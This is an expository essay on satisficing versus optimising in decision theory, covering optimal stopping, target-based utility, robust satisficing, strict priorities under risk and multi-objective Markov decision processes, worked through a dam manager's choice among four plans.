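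Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000, and has to take whatever comes on day four. The lowest price worth accepting on each earlier day depends on the next day's, so the seller works backwards from day four.

- On day three, waiting brings an average of $150,000, so that is the acceptance price.
- On day two, waiting leads to an even chance of an acceptable offer on day three, worth $175,000 on average, and otherwise to $150,000 on average. The acceptance price is $162,500.
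- On day one, the same calculation gives about $169,500.

This seller is optimising, and worked out every price before the first offer arrived. An onlooker, however, would see an aspiration level that falls after each disappointment, as in Simon's account of satisficing.

If there is no deadline and each further search costs the same, the best aspiration level stays constant. The shoppers in the television experiment should have bought at any price below 789 because, at 789, another visit would save 15 on average, exactly what a visit cost.

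An acceptance price is easy to use, but calculating one requires what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the chances of every later offer. A seller without that information can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Simon thought this "more bumbling kind of rationality" was good enough in many practical situations.

A further obstacle with several goals is that the theory of optimal stopping can't be used to decide when to stop until the decision-maker has a utility function. Suppose the engineers' next plan is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and a manager who refuses the current plan has to take the next one. On average, the next plan scores 5.25 for both farms and fish. If the manager applies Simon's rule to each goal separately, all four plans fail, since each scores below 5.25 on at least one goal. If the manager weights the goals equally, the next plan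 is worth 5.25 on average, so the manager should accept A or C, which are worth 6, and refuse B or D. If the manager judges plans by their lower score, the next plan is worth 3.25 on average, and the manager should accept B or D and refuse A or C.

### The regress problem

In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), Schmidtz compares the satisficer with a subtle optimiser who takes into account the resources used in searching. The subtle optimiser stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the value of finding it, is less than the value of the time, effort and money needed to keep looking. The satisficer may stop at the same point but needs to know much less.

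Schmidtz gives the example of a shopper choosing toothpaste. The shopper could compare brands until further comparison was no longer worth the trouble. But finding that point would also take searching, because the shopper would have to learn how likely a better brand is, and toothpastes may differ too little to justify the effort.

This leads to a regress. The shopper could calculate whether that information is worth collecting, but the calculation takes effort too, so the shopper would first have to decide whether to do it, and so on. Someone who had to optimise every decision would never begin. The physicist Edward Fredkin noticed a related problem. The closer two options are in value, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters, so people may spend the most time on their least important decisions.

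Because of the regress, nobody can optimise at every level of decision, so at some point people have to rely on habit, a guess or a rule of thumb. But that rule need not be an aspiration level. A shopper who allows thirty seconds and takes the best tube seen so far also avoids the regress, and a satisficer who tries to justify an aspiration level can fall into it. Simon accepted that people might set their aspiration levels rationally, and asked only that theorists make clear which level of decision they are discussing.

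Schmidtz suggests that the limits come from a person's wider goals. Someone who wants life as a whole to go well can't spend the time needed to find the best house, the best wardrobe and the best toothpaste. House hunters who know exactly what they want should stop at the first house that fits, while those who don't should usually set a time limit and take the best house they find. They can revise either rule, since finding a satisfactory house within five minutes may mean the standard was too low.

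### Turning down a better option that is free

None of this helps justify the manager's choice of D when B is on the same desk. *We Are Optimizers* describes a similar case, in which a house seller has five offers, each 20% higher than the one before. All five are open at once, and the seller knows that only the price matters. Could it be rational to take the fourth?

The philosopher Michael Slote argued that satisficing can be rational. He held that whether a choice is justified depends on the chooser's beliefs, so someone who values moderation can rationally be content with a modest sum. *We Are Optimizers* replies that this makes rationality trivial, because almost any choice suits somebody's beliefs. On Slote's view, a person going blind from overwork could rationally insist on earning as much as possible. A more direct objection is that the seller likes the fourth offer for its price,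 and so has reason to prefer the fifth, which has a better price.

Slote also points out that constant optimisers have to plan more and suffer anxieties that casual people avoid. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, give some evidence for this, reporting that satisficers tend to be happier than maximisers, although they may get worse outcomes. Schmidtz replies that Slote's point counts only against optimising each small part of life. Someone who wants the best life overall would satisfice often, partly to avoid the anxiety, so the point supports satisficing as a means to that end.

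Other defenders rely on examples. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when someone offered her a trip to Rome. She expected to be happier in Rome but stayed where she was, which seems reasonable. *We Are Optimizers* supplies some numbers. Suppose seven days remain, a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units and a day in Rome 12, the journey takes a day, and the hassle takes away 2 units. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying (7 × 10). With slightly more hassle, staying is the best choice, so the example doesn't show that she turned down anything better.

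*We Are Optimizers* generalises this reply. Any good reason for taking the lesser option, such as friendship with a buyer or the virtue of moderation, is a further value, and the option may no longer be the lesser one once that value is counted. The argument is strong when the chooser really holds the further value. Without that restriction, every choice would count as optimising, because an observer can always invent a value that makes a choice come out best.

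In the reservoir example, the goals are fixed in advance and give no reason to take D when B is just as easy to adopt, so satisficing as an end looks irrational there. But a manager with no way of weighing farms against fish can't say that any of A, B and C is better than another, so choosing B as good enough doesn't mean turning down something better. The objection applies only to dominated plans, which a manager who already has all the plans can easily remove first.

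### Whether "good enough" needs an overall measure

Richardson (2009), in *Satisficing*, raises a different difficulty. He agrees that optimising seldom describes how people deliberate and values Simon's broad point, but he objects to making satisficing a decision strategy of its own, because such a strategy needs a measure of what is good enough. He argues that if the strategy is to respect trade-offs among incommensurable values and still differ from optimising, its defenders have to define "good enough" through a highly idealised account of what the person prefers. But satisficing was supposed to help people who lack such clear preferences.

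Schmidtz's article illustrates the worry with an anecdote about Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house before looking for one and decided to buy the first house that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote the article. The rule saved him a great deal of searching, but it relied on an overall score that gave every feature the same weight.

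Setting a separate level for each goal, as Simon does, avoids this difficulty, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) stress in *Satisficing*. But the difficulty returns if the manager dislikes the results. If the levels are 4 for water and 4 for habitat, D is acceptable and a plan scoring 10 for water and 3.9 for habitat is not. A manager who finds that absurd wants a large surplus of water to make up for a tiny shortfall in habitat, and has to decide how much surplus makes up for a given shortfall.

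Even so, the manager doesn't need a full ranking to decide which plans are acceptable. The manager can accept (10, 3.9) and (5, 5) and reject (10, 2) without knowing which of the first two is better. Some levels also don't come from preferences. If biologists find that the fish die out below a score of 4, the manager has a reason to set that level without comparing fish with farm water. Richardson's charge is more serious for goals like pleasantness or prestige, where nothing outside the person's preferences sets the level.

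### Aiming at an uncertain target

Targets seem to belong to satisficing, but Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that expected-utility theory can use them too. Take a utility function u that rises with the score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The chance that a random target T is no higher than x also rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. We can therefore choose T so that this chance equals u(x) for every score. If T is independent of a plan's result X, then

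E[u(X)] = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T)

The plan with the highest expected utility is the plan most likely to reach the target.

Suppose the farmers will need 4 units of water with probability 0.6 and 10 units with probability 0.4. A plan that is certain to deliver 5 units has a 0.6 chance of meeting their need. A plan with an even chance of delivering 10 or 2 units has a 0.5 chance. Someone who assigns a utility of 0 to less than 4 units, 0.6 to at least 4 but less than 10, and 1 to 10 units would calculate the same two numbers as expected utilities, and would make the same choice as someone maximising the chance of meeting the need.

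Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a similar result for the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which use the decision-maker's own probabilities. If someone obeys those axioms, nobody can tell whether they are maximising expected utility or the chance of reaching an uncertain target. The target version also suggests why people avoid risk. If low targets are the most likely, the first few units raise the chance of success the most, so a safe middling result is better than a gamble.

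The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the result. If farmers need more water in dry years, when the dam also delivers less, a single utility function for water no longer fits. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world, such as a dry or a wet year.

With several goals, whether satisficing can be rational depends on how many targets have to be met. Suppose the farm and fish targets are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10.

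| Plan | Chance of meeting both targets | Chance of meeting at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (10, 2) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| B (5, 5) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C (2, 10) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| D (4, 4) | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The first column is the product of the scores divided by 100, so a manager who needs to meet both targets should use the product rule and choose plan B. A manager who needs to meet only one should choose A or C. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares the first case to a machine that breaks down when any part fails, and the second to a machine that breaks down only when every part fails.

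*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* warns that the translation doesn't always work with several goals. The cautious manager described earlier gave a utility of 1 to the best result on both goals, 0 to the worst on both, and 0.7 to the best on one with the worst on the other. These utilities can't be the chances of meeting both targets. If they were, the worst farm score would meet its target 70% of the time, and so would the worst fish score. The worst plan would then meet both targets at least 40% of the time, but its utility is 0. This manager can still think in targets, but has to value meeting one target at 0.7 and meeting both at 1.

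These results narrow the difference between optimising and satisficing. Someone who maximises the chance of reaching a target still compares all the options and picks the one with the highest chance, and Bordley and LiCalzi say that they are keeping the optimising principle. But if the target is known and the results are certain, every satisfactory option reaches it with probability 1, so they all tie for first place. A manager who cares only about reaching 4 on both goals therefore loses nothing by taking D. The remaining difference is that satisficing stops searching at the first option that passes.

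### How people stop searching

Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that choices alone can't show whether someone is satisficing. A researcher also needs to know which options the person looked at, and in what order. A satisficer should choose the last option they examined, unless they examined every option, and should be less likely to keep searching after seeing a good one.

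In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked participants to choose among amounts of money written as strings of additions and subtractions, so it took effort to work out what each option was worth. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, with three or seven operations in each option. Most participants searched through the options one by one and stopped when they found one above a certain level. With 10 options, the estimated level was $9.54 for three operations and $6.36 for seven. With 40 options, the levels were $15.54 and $10.84.

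Optimal stopping explains why people settled for less when the sums were harder, since evaluating each further option took more effort. It doesn't explain why they set a higher standard when the list was longer. As long as unread options remain, reading one more brings the same expected gain whether the list has 10 options or 40. People may have felt that a longer list ought to contain something better.

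Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure from displays with different numbers of options. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

### When simple rules do well

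These experiments had a right answer that participants could have found with enough time. Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the options, possible outcomes and their probabilities are all known. In the house sale with known odds, for example, no other acceptance prices can bring more on average than the calculated ones.

Artinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of problem in which nobody can calculate the best option. Some are too large, like chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Others are open-ended, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Savage gave planning a picnic as an example his theory didn't cover. In such cases, they write, satisficing can outperform more complex strategies.

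The best-known evidence comes from *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996), which studied simple rules for judgements such as which of two cities is larger. One rule, Take The Best, checks clues such as whether a city is a national capital, starting with the most reliable. It stops at the first clue that distinguishes the two cities. In the paper's comparison, it was about as accurate as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together.

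One explanation is that a formula with many variables partly fits chance patterns in the data it was built from, so it describes past cases very well but predicts new ones less well. Artinger and colleagues therefore want researchers to test rival strategies on new cases. The city-size result is weaker evidence about choices with several goals, because the clues all help estimate one fact, whereas farm water and fish habitat both matter in themselves. A manager who chose between two plans by the first goal on which they differed would be giving that goal strict priority, which the next section discusses.

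Success also depends heavily on the aspiration level. Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight slot machines whose payout rates were random. When the aspiration level was midway between the true payout rates of the two best machines, their satisficing learner lost less than a rival satisficing method. When the level was 100%, their learner's losses grew in proportion to the number of trials.

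The two machines from the last section, which pay out 60% and 30% of the time, show why. With an aspiration level of 45%, only the better machine is satisfactory, so satisficing and optimising lead to the same choice. With a level of 25%, both are satisfactory, and the learner may settle on the worse one. With a level of 90%, neither is satisfactory, and the learner keeps using the worse machine some of the time, so it gets about 100 fewer payouts in every 1,000 trials than if it always used the better one.

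Setting the midway level requires knowing roughly how good the two best machines are. This gives the learner a large advantage, because it is much of what the learner is trying to find out. Thompson sampling doesn't need this information. Shinriki and colleagues say that proving one method superior was not their main aim, and their results don't show that a satisficer without this information would do better.

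### Robust satisficing

Schwartz and colleagues propose another procedure for open-ended uncertainty. A student choosing a college can't know whether a favourite professor will leave or whether their own interests will change, and any probabilities the student assigned would be mostly invented. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the student decide what would be good enough, then choose the college that would remain good enough under the widest range of conditions. They call this robust satisficing. It comes from info-gap decision theory, which Ben-Haim developed and researchers have applied to problems from conservation to monetary policy.

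An option's robustness is the largest error h such that the option is still satisfactory whenever the estimates are wrong by h or less. Suppose the manager's levels are (4, 4) and every score in the table could be wrong by the same amount. Plan B remains satisfactory for errors up to 1, D has no margin for error, and A and C fail even if the estimates are right, so the manager chooses B. When the possible errors are equal, a plan's robustness is its smaller surplus, which is also the main quantity the staff maximise in Wierzbicki's method.

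The most robust option depends on the target, and it may not be the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose plan P has an estimated total value of 8 but loses 3 for each unit of error in the rainfall forecast, while plan Q has an estimated value of 6 and loses only 1. If the manager needs a total of 5.5, P is more robust, because it can absorb an error of about 0.8 and Q only 0.5. If 4 is enough, Q is more robust, because it can absorb an error of 2 and P only about 1.3.

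The usual criticism is that robust satisficing is worst-case optimisation under another name. Maximin picks the plan with the best worst-case result for a given size of error, while robust satisficing picks the plan that can absorb the largest error and still reach a given target. With a target of 4, the manager picks Q, which can absorb errors of up to 2. At an error of 2, Q's worst total is 4 and P's is 2, so maximin also picks Q. This holds in general, because at the largest error the most robust plan can absorb, that plan still reaches the target in the worst case and every less robust plan falls short.

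Schwartz and colleagues call the worst-case approach "a kind of cousin" of theirs. They reply that people sometimes can't say what the worst outcome would be, and that their own aim is a good enough result in many different conditions rather than protection against disaster. The first reply identifies a practical advantage, since someone saving for retirement may find it easier to name a target of $1 million than to say how wrong the forecasts could be. The second is less convincing, because the calculation still depends only on the worst result within each range of errors. They also admit that they are maximising confidence in a good enough outcome, which makes robust satisficing a form of optimising in the terms used here.

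The method needs no probabilities, but it does need a way to compare errors on different goals. Suppose a new plan scores (4.8, 6). If errors are equally large for farms and fish, the new plan can absorb an error of only 0.8, so B is more robust. If fish estimates are typically twice as far off as farm estimates, the new plan is more robust, because it can still absorb 0.8 on the farm scale while B can absorb only 0.5. The student likewise has to decide how many departing professors are equivalent to a change of interests.

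## Fixed limits and strict priorities

A manager can set a target for one goal and still maximise another. Suppose biologists find that the fish stock recovers only if the habitat score is at least 5. The manager rules out every plan below 5 and takes the one with the most farm water among the rest. Plans A (10, 2) and D (4, 4) fail, and B (5, 5) supplies more water than C (2, 10). The manager therefore picks B, which no weighted sum of the scores selects. This procedure is constrained optimisation:

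maximise x₁ subject to x₂ ≥ 5

The manager can reach the other plans on the frontier by changing the limit. A limit of 2 or less selects A, a limit above 2 and up to 5 selects B, and a limit above 5 and up to 10 selects C. As with the Chebyshev rule, a plan scoring (5, 8) would tie with B, so the manager should break ties by the fish score.

Like an aspiration level, the limit excludes near misses such as (10, 4.9). Many limits are less rigid in practice, and Wierzbicki notes that people can get round some of them by ingenuity or by giving up other resources. He suggests treating a budget or a deadline as one more objective with an aspiration level.

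### When a limit acts like a weight

Limits and weights are sometimes two ways of describing the same choice. The link between them is the Lagrange multiplier, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It is a price λ, in units of farm water, for each unit of fish habitat. Instead of imposing the limit x₂ ≥ k, the manager maximises

x₁ + λ(x₂ − k)

and looks for a price at which the best plan just meets the limit. Since k is fixed, this is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which fish count λ times as much as farms.

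Suppose the dam could deliver any positive farm-water score x₁ and fish score x₂ with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 100. This set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two available points stays inside it. If the fish score must be at least 6, the best point for farm water is (8, 6). A manager with no limit who maximised x₁ + 0.75x₂ would choose the same point. The weight of 0.75 is also the rate at which farm water falls as the limit rises, so raising the limit from 6 to 6.1 reduces farm water by about 0.075. For convex sets like this one, a suitable weight exists for every limit that some option exceeds. The weight is zero if the manager would have met the limit anyway.

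The match holds only for one set of options. If a drought shrinks the set to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 64, a manager who keeps the limit gets about (5.3, 6), while one who keeps the weight gets (6.4, 4.8). Keeping the limit maintains the fish score, but an extra unit of it now requires giving up more of the other score. Keeping the weight holds that trade-off rate constant, so the fish score falls.

The four plans don't form a convex set, and no weights select B, so a weight can't replace a limit of 5. Even at the relative weight most favourable to B, which is 1, A and C both score 7, two more than B.

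### Limits on averages, outcomes and probabilities

A manager who only needs the fish score to average 5 can get those two units. Running A in five eighths of seasons and C in the rest gives an average of (7, 5), which beats B. But the fish score is 2 in most seasons, so this schedule, like the coin toss between A and C, doesn't work for fish that need habitat every year.

A limit on the probability of failure lies between these two. The manager might require a fish score of at least 5 in 80% of seasons, and could then run A in the other 20%. With farm water as the objective, the three kinds of limit lead to these choices:

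| Fish score of at least 5 | Best choice | Average scores | Seasons below 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In every season | B always | (5, 5) | None |
| On average | A in 62.5% of seasons, C in the rest | (7, 5) | 62.5% |
| In 80% of seasons | A in 20% of seasons, B in the rest | (6, 4.4) | 20% |

Limits on probability are useful when nobody can guarantee a result. If one winter in a thousand is so dry that the fish score falls below 5 under any plan, a limit on every outcome rules out all the plans, while a limit on probability doesn't. But a limit on probability doesn't account for how bad the failures are, so the schedule in the last row would still pass if plan A scored 0 for fish. A further limit on the average score in the worst fifth of seasons would rule that schedule out.

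The period matters as well. A 1% chance of failure each year becomes a chance of about 40% over fifty years if the years are independent. (The next section takes up limits that apply to a whole sequence of choices.)

### Goal programming and priority orders

In goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper helped to develop around 1961, the manager sets a target kᵢ for each goal and minimises the weighted total of the shortfalls:

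w₁ × max(0, k₁ − x₁) + w₂ × max(0, k₂ − x₂)

With targets of (6, 6) and both weights equal to 1, B is the best plan because it falls short by 2 in total, while the other three fall short by 4 each. B remains the best unless one goal's shortfalls are weighted more than three times as heavily as the other's. Weighting can lead to B here because the weights apply only to shortfalls, so farm water beyond 6 doesn't count in plan A's favour.

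The same feature causes trouble when the targets are easy. With targets of (4, 4), B and D both have a total shortfall of zero, so the method gives no reason to prefer B. Wierzbicki's achievement functions, which he presents as a generalisation of goal programming, can avoid this by also counting surpluses.

A manager who won't accept a lower fish score for any gain in farm water can use a lexicographic order, comparing plans by fish score and using farm water only to break ties. This selects C. It would also rank a plan scoring (0, 10.1) above one scoring (100, 10). When scores vary continuously, exact ties are so rare that the lower-priority goal hardly ever matters.

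Thresholds make the order less extreme. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, describes a version from reinforcement learning in which a score above its threshold counts only as the threshold:

capped score = min(xᵢ, tᵢ)

The last goal in the order has no cap. With a fish threshold of 5, the capped fish scores are 2 for A, 5 for B, 5 for C and 4 for D. B and C tie, and B wins on farm water. Dornheim trained one neural network to follow this rule for many thresholds, so that operators could change a threshold without retraining it. In one test, the network controlled a machine that presses sheet metal into shape.

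The methods give different results as the fish requirement rises:

| Procedure | Requirement of 5 | Requirement of 6 | Requirement of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most farm water within the limit | B | C | No plan |
| Goal programming, farm target of 6, equal weights | B | B | C |
| Lexicographic order, fish first | C | C | C |
| Thresholded order, fish first | B | C | C |

A thresholded order gives the same result as a limit as long as some plan reaches the threshold. If none does, the order becomes a strict priority. With a threshold of 12 on the second score, a plan scoring (0, 10.1) would again beat one scoring (100, 10).

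### Strict priority under risk

Strict priorities are most appealing when lives are at stake. Many people think it is wrong to let one person die to spare any number of others a mild headache. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* explores one reason for this view. Anyone with a headache would have a duty to put up with it if that saved a stranger's life, so no sufferer has a claim that competes with the stranger's, and the headaches don't add up to one. This argument could support putting the lives of people below a dam ahead of minor conveniences, but it doesn't support a strict priority for fish over farm water.

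But almost anything people do has some chance of killing someone, so a defender of strict priority has to say which chances count. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that no answer is satisfactory.

A simple way to make every chance of death count is to treat death as infinitely bad, but then all risks of death become equally bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in ten million. Infinity multiplied by any of these is still infinity, so the model gives no reason to prefer the safest drug. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, avoids this by keeping separate averages for the higher and lower goals and comparing the lower averages only if the higher ones are equal, so the doctor chooses the safest drug.

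Even then, the top goal determines nearly every choice. Suppose preventing deaths takes strict priority over relieving pain. If driving to a pharmacy has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, nobody may drive there to relieve a headache, or even a million headaches. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would outweigh any gain in lesser goods. In Huemer's example, if any chance of a masterpiece counts, donors should give everything to art schools and nothing to improve lives that are barely worth living.

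Counting only certain harms has the opposite fault. Hardly anything is certain, so the priority would almost never apply.

The remaining possibility is a risk threshold, such as 5%. Two acts that each have an independent 4% chance of causing a death could then both be permissible if they do enough good. Together they have a 7.8% chance of causing at least one death, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer objects that if each act is right whether or not one does the other, doing both should be right too.

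A threshold also makes the answer depend on whether someone's choices are counted as one action or several. In another of Huemer's cases, a donor has $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each to continue working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. If the donor treats the gifts as two separate actions, each is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. If the donor treats them as one action, the combined chance of a masterpiece passes the threshold, and giving the money to the artists is required.

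### Replies to the problem of risk

Huemer argues that applying the threshold to a whole series of acts would shut down the courts. Suppose judges convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the 5% threshold. Over a million convictions, they could still expect to punish up to 50 innocent people, and the chance of punishing at least one could be almost 100%. If each juror had a separate allowance of risk, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury and whom they had convicted before. His objection is strong for a legal system but weaker for a single dam, whose designers can set one limit for its working life and divide it among the years.

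Another approach limits the risk to each person instead of the total. Courts could then continue, because any one innocent person is unlikely to be convicted. But Huemer considers a rule that nobody may face more than a 10% chance of being wrongly killed, and describes a soldier who can end a war in two ways. The soldier can shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shooting and permits the bombing. A limit on individual risk therefore needs to be combined with some concern for the total number of deaths.

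The problem also remains if only intended harms count, because someone who deliberately harms a suspect for a greater good still has to decide how likely it must be that the suspect is guilty.

Lee-Stronach argues that people with limited time make better decisions if they ignore remote possibilities. In one example, an official who puts public safety strictly above passengers' satisfaction must decide whether to raise a speed limit. Raising it has a 0.1% chance of making the public careless, with a safety loss of 1,000. Keeping it has a 45% chance of doing so, with a loss of 2. The average losses are 1 and 0.9, so the official should keep the limit. But Lee-Stronach lets the official ignore any possibility that is less than 1/99 as likely as the most likely one. This rules out the 0.1% chance, so raising the limit seems perfectly safe and the official raises it.

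This example seems to count against the proposal, because the official chooses the option that is more dangerous on average. But Lee-Stronach says the cut-off should depend on the stakes, and a cost of 1,000 may call for a stricter one.

Smith raises a different difficulty, which is that the verdict can depend on how someone divides the outcomes. Suppose that ten of ten million pills are poisoned and the rest cure headaches, and that people may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, so they may not ignore it. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so someone who lists the ten outcomes separately may ignore all of them. If they also list every harmless pill separately, they have no outcomes left to consider. Lee-Stronach's cut-off always keeps the most likely outcome,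 so it never excludes everything, but its verdict can still change with how the outcomes are divided.

Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, where abnormality means how much explanation an outcome would need. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car needs a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, even if we divide the outcomes more finely. But by the same reasoning, we couldn't ignore a single poisoned pill among ten million, although picking a pill would be no more likely to kill us than the drive.

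In Smith's theory, the possibility that at least one of several crashes happens is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them, so abnormality doesn't add up as probability does. This blocks Huemer's argument about combining small risks. But if each crash is abnormal enough to ignore, a planner could also ignore the deaths from a billion such drives, even though about a hundred people would probably die.

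A cap on the value of the lower goal seems more promising to me. Lee-Stronach shows in *Morality, Uncertainty* that it can combine strict priority under certainty with sensible verdicts about risk, and *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) also answers the critics with ordinary expected utility theory. Suppose each further headache matters half as much as the one before, and all headaches together matter at most a millionth as much as one death. Then no number of headaches outweighs a certain death, or even a two-in-a-million chance of one. But the first headache is worth half the cap, so relieving it justifies a drive with a one-in-ten-million chance of a death.

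Small risks add up in this model, but the benefit of taking each further risk shrinks, so whether one drive is worthwhile depends on how many headaches other drives have already relieved. Smith objects that this gives different weight to different people's wellbeing. The objection is serious for headaches, but it has little force against a cap on farm water, because a farmer's hundredth unit of water is usually worth less than the first.

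Huemer prefers to give up strict priority. If a harm that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, a chance p of that harm has weight p × W. Small risks then add up in the ordinary way, but enough small benefits can justify a certain death, which defenders of strict priority wanted to rule out.

### When no option respects every limit

A manager who requires a score of at least 6 on both goals has no acceptable plan. Treating all the plans as equally unacceptable would be a mistake, because B still dominates D. Lee-Stronach proves a general version of this point in *Morality, Uncertainty*. When every available act is too risky, a rule that forbids each act solely because of that act's own level of risk can't favour the less wrongful of two acts that do equal good.

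The manager therefore needs a fallback rule. Goal programming with equal weights selects B, while a priority order with thresholds selects C if fish rank first and A if farms do.

Some computer methods find a compromise automatically by starting from a trial plan and repeatedly moving it towards each limit. Suppose farmers need a summer release of at least 6 and boat owners need one of at most 4. A program that repeatedly finds the nearest acceptable release for each group and averages the two will settle at 5. Barshad and Censor (2025), in *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions*, study methods of this kind that also make small changes to reduce a cost along the way. These methods don't look for the lowest possible cost, which Barshad and Censor compare to Simon's satisficing. The changes don't always lead to a cheaper result than the same method would reach without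 them. Barshad and Censor prove that the result is at least as cheap under certain conditions, but users generally can't check these conditions while the program runs.

Whether a compromise makes sense depends on what happens just short of each limit. If harm grows gradually, missing both limits by 1 may be the best available result. But suppose the fish die out if their score is below 6, and the crops fail if theirs is. Plan B then loses both, while A saves the crops and C saves the fish. The manager should choose between A and C, but the limits alone don't determine which.

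## When earlier choices change the value of later ones

The manager runs the dam year after year, and a plan that would be a poor choice on its own can be the best one to follow last season's plan. The standard model of such decisions is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has six parts:

- the states the world can be in, such as the water level behind the dam
- the available actions, such as the four plans
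- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
- a reward for each step, with one score per objective
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which multiplies a score once for every step of delay
- the probability of starting in each state

Markov decision processes are named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In such a process, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, regardless of earlier states and actions.

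If three seasons of plan A shrink the fish stock, the modeller can include the stock's size in the state, and ordinary planning methods will account for it. But the best choice can depend on the past even when nothing about the river has changed.

### Why the running total matters

Suppose the manager runs the dam for two seasons, both seasons count equally, and the utility is the lower of the two total scores. Choosing A and then C gives totals of (12, 12) and a utility of 12, while choosing A twice gives (20, 4) and a utility of 4.

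| First season | Then A | Then B | Then C | Then D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The best second plan is C after A, A after C, and B after either B or D. The reservoir is in the same state every time, so a policy that depends only on that state can't do better than choosing B twice, which is worth 10. As Hayes and colleagues note, White showed in 1982 that with several objectives it can help to let a policy depend on the rewards so far.

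Planners usually solve long problems by working backwards with the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. With a single reward, it is

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the next states)]

where V(s) is the best total the planner can expect from state s onwards. The equation works because the rewards already collected add the same amount to every possible future, so they can't change which future is best. A non-linear utility breaks this. If R is the total so far and F is the total still to come, then in general

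max E[u(R + F)] ≠ u(R) + max E[u(F)]

After a season of A, the left side is 12, which the manager gets by choosing C. The right side is 2 + 5 = 7 and leads the manager to choose B, because B is the best plan for someone who starts from nothing. With a weighted sum, the two sides are always equal.

The remedy is to include the running total in the state, so that a manager with (10, 2) is in a different state from one with (2, 10). This takes much less memory than storing the full history. Over ten seasons, the manager can follow 1,048,576 sequences of the four plans, but these lead to at most 286 totals, because the order of the plans doesn't affect the sum.

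Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, also change the reward so that standard methods can add it up. The reward for each step becomes the increase in utility it brings:

new reward = u(R + r) − u(R)

A season of A raises the utility from 0 to 2, and a season of C then raises it to 12. These rewards of 2 and 10 add up to the utility of the whole sequence. Two seasons of B earn only 5 each, so a program that maximises the sum of rewards will combine A and C.

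### The utility of the average and the average utility

When the results are uncertain, the planner also has to decide whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging. Under the scalarised expected returns criterion, the planner averages the possible returns G and then takes the utility of that average, u(E[G]). Under the expected scalarised returns criterion, the planner takes the utility of each possible return and then averages those utilities, E[u(G)].

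The two are equal for a weighted sum, but not for the lower of two scores:

| Choice for one season | Utility of the average | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss between A and C | 6 | 2 |
| Plan B | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss averages (6, 6), but whichever way the coin lands, the lower score that season is 2.

The utility of the average suits a decision that someone repeats many times, provided that good results can make up for bad ones. The average utility suits a decision someone makes once. A patient choosing a treatment, for example, gains nothing from how well it balances cure and side effects across other patients. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, illustrate the difference with a power station. If the law limits its emissions over a year, the average matters because a clean day can make up for a dirty one, but if the city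 fines it for every day above a limit, each day's result matters.

It can take many repetitions before the average is a good guide. Suppose the manager tosses a coin between A and C every season, and the utility is the lower total at the end. Over two seasons, the average utility is 8, compared with 10 for always choosing B. The coin tosses only overtake B after ten seasons, by 50.2 to 50. After a hundred seasons they are well ahead, by about 568 to 500. (Alternating between A and C without a coin is better still, with a utility of 600.)

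The criteria can also disagree for someone who likes extreme results. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues give an example in which the utility is the sum of the squared scores. One lottery offers an even chance of (4, 3) or (2, 3). Another offers (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The utility of the average is higher for the safer lottery, at 18 against about 12. The average utility is slightly higher for the riskier one, at 19.4 against 19, because the rare score of 10 contributes 100 when squared.

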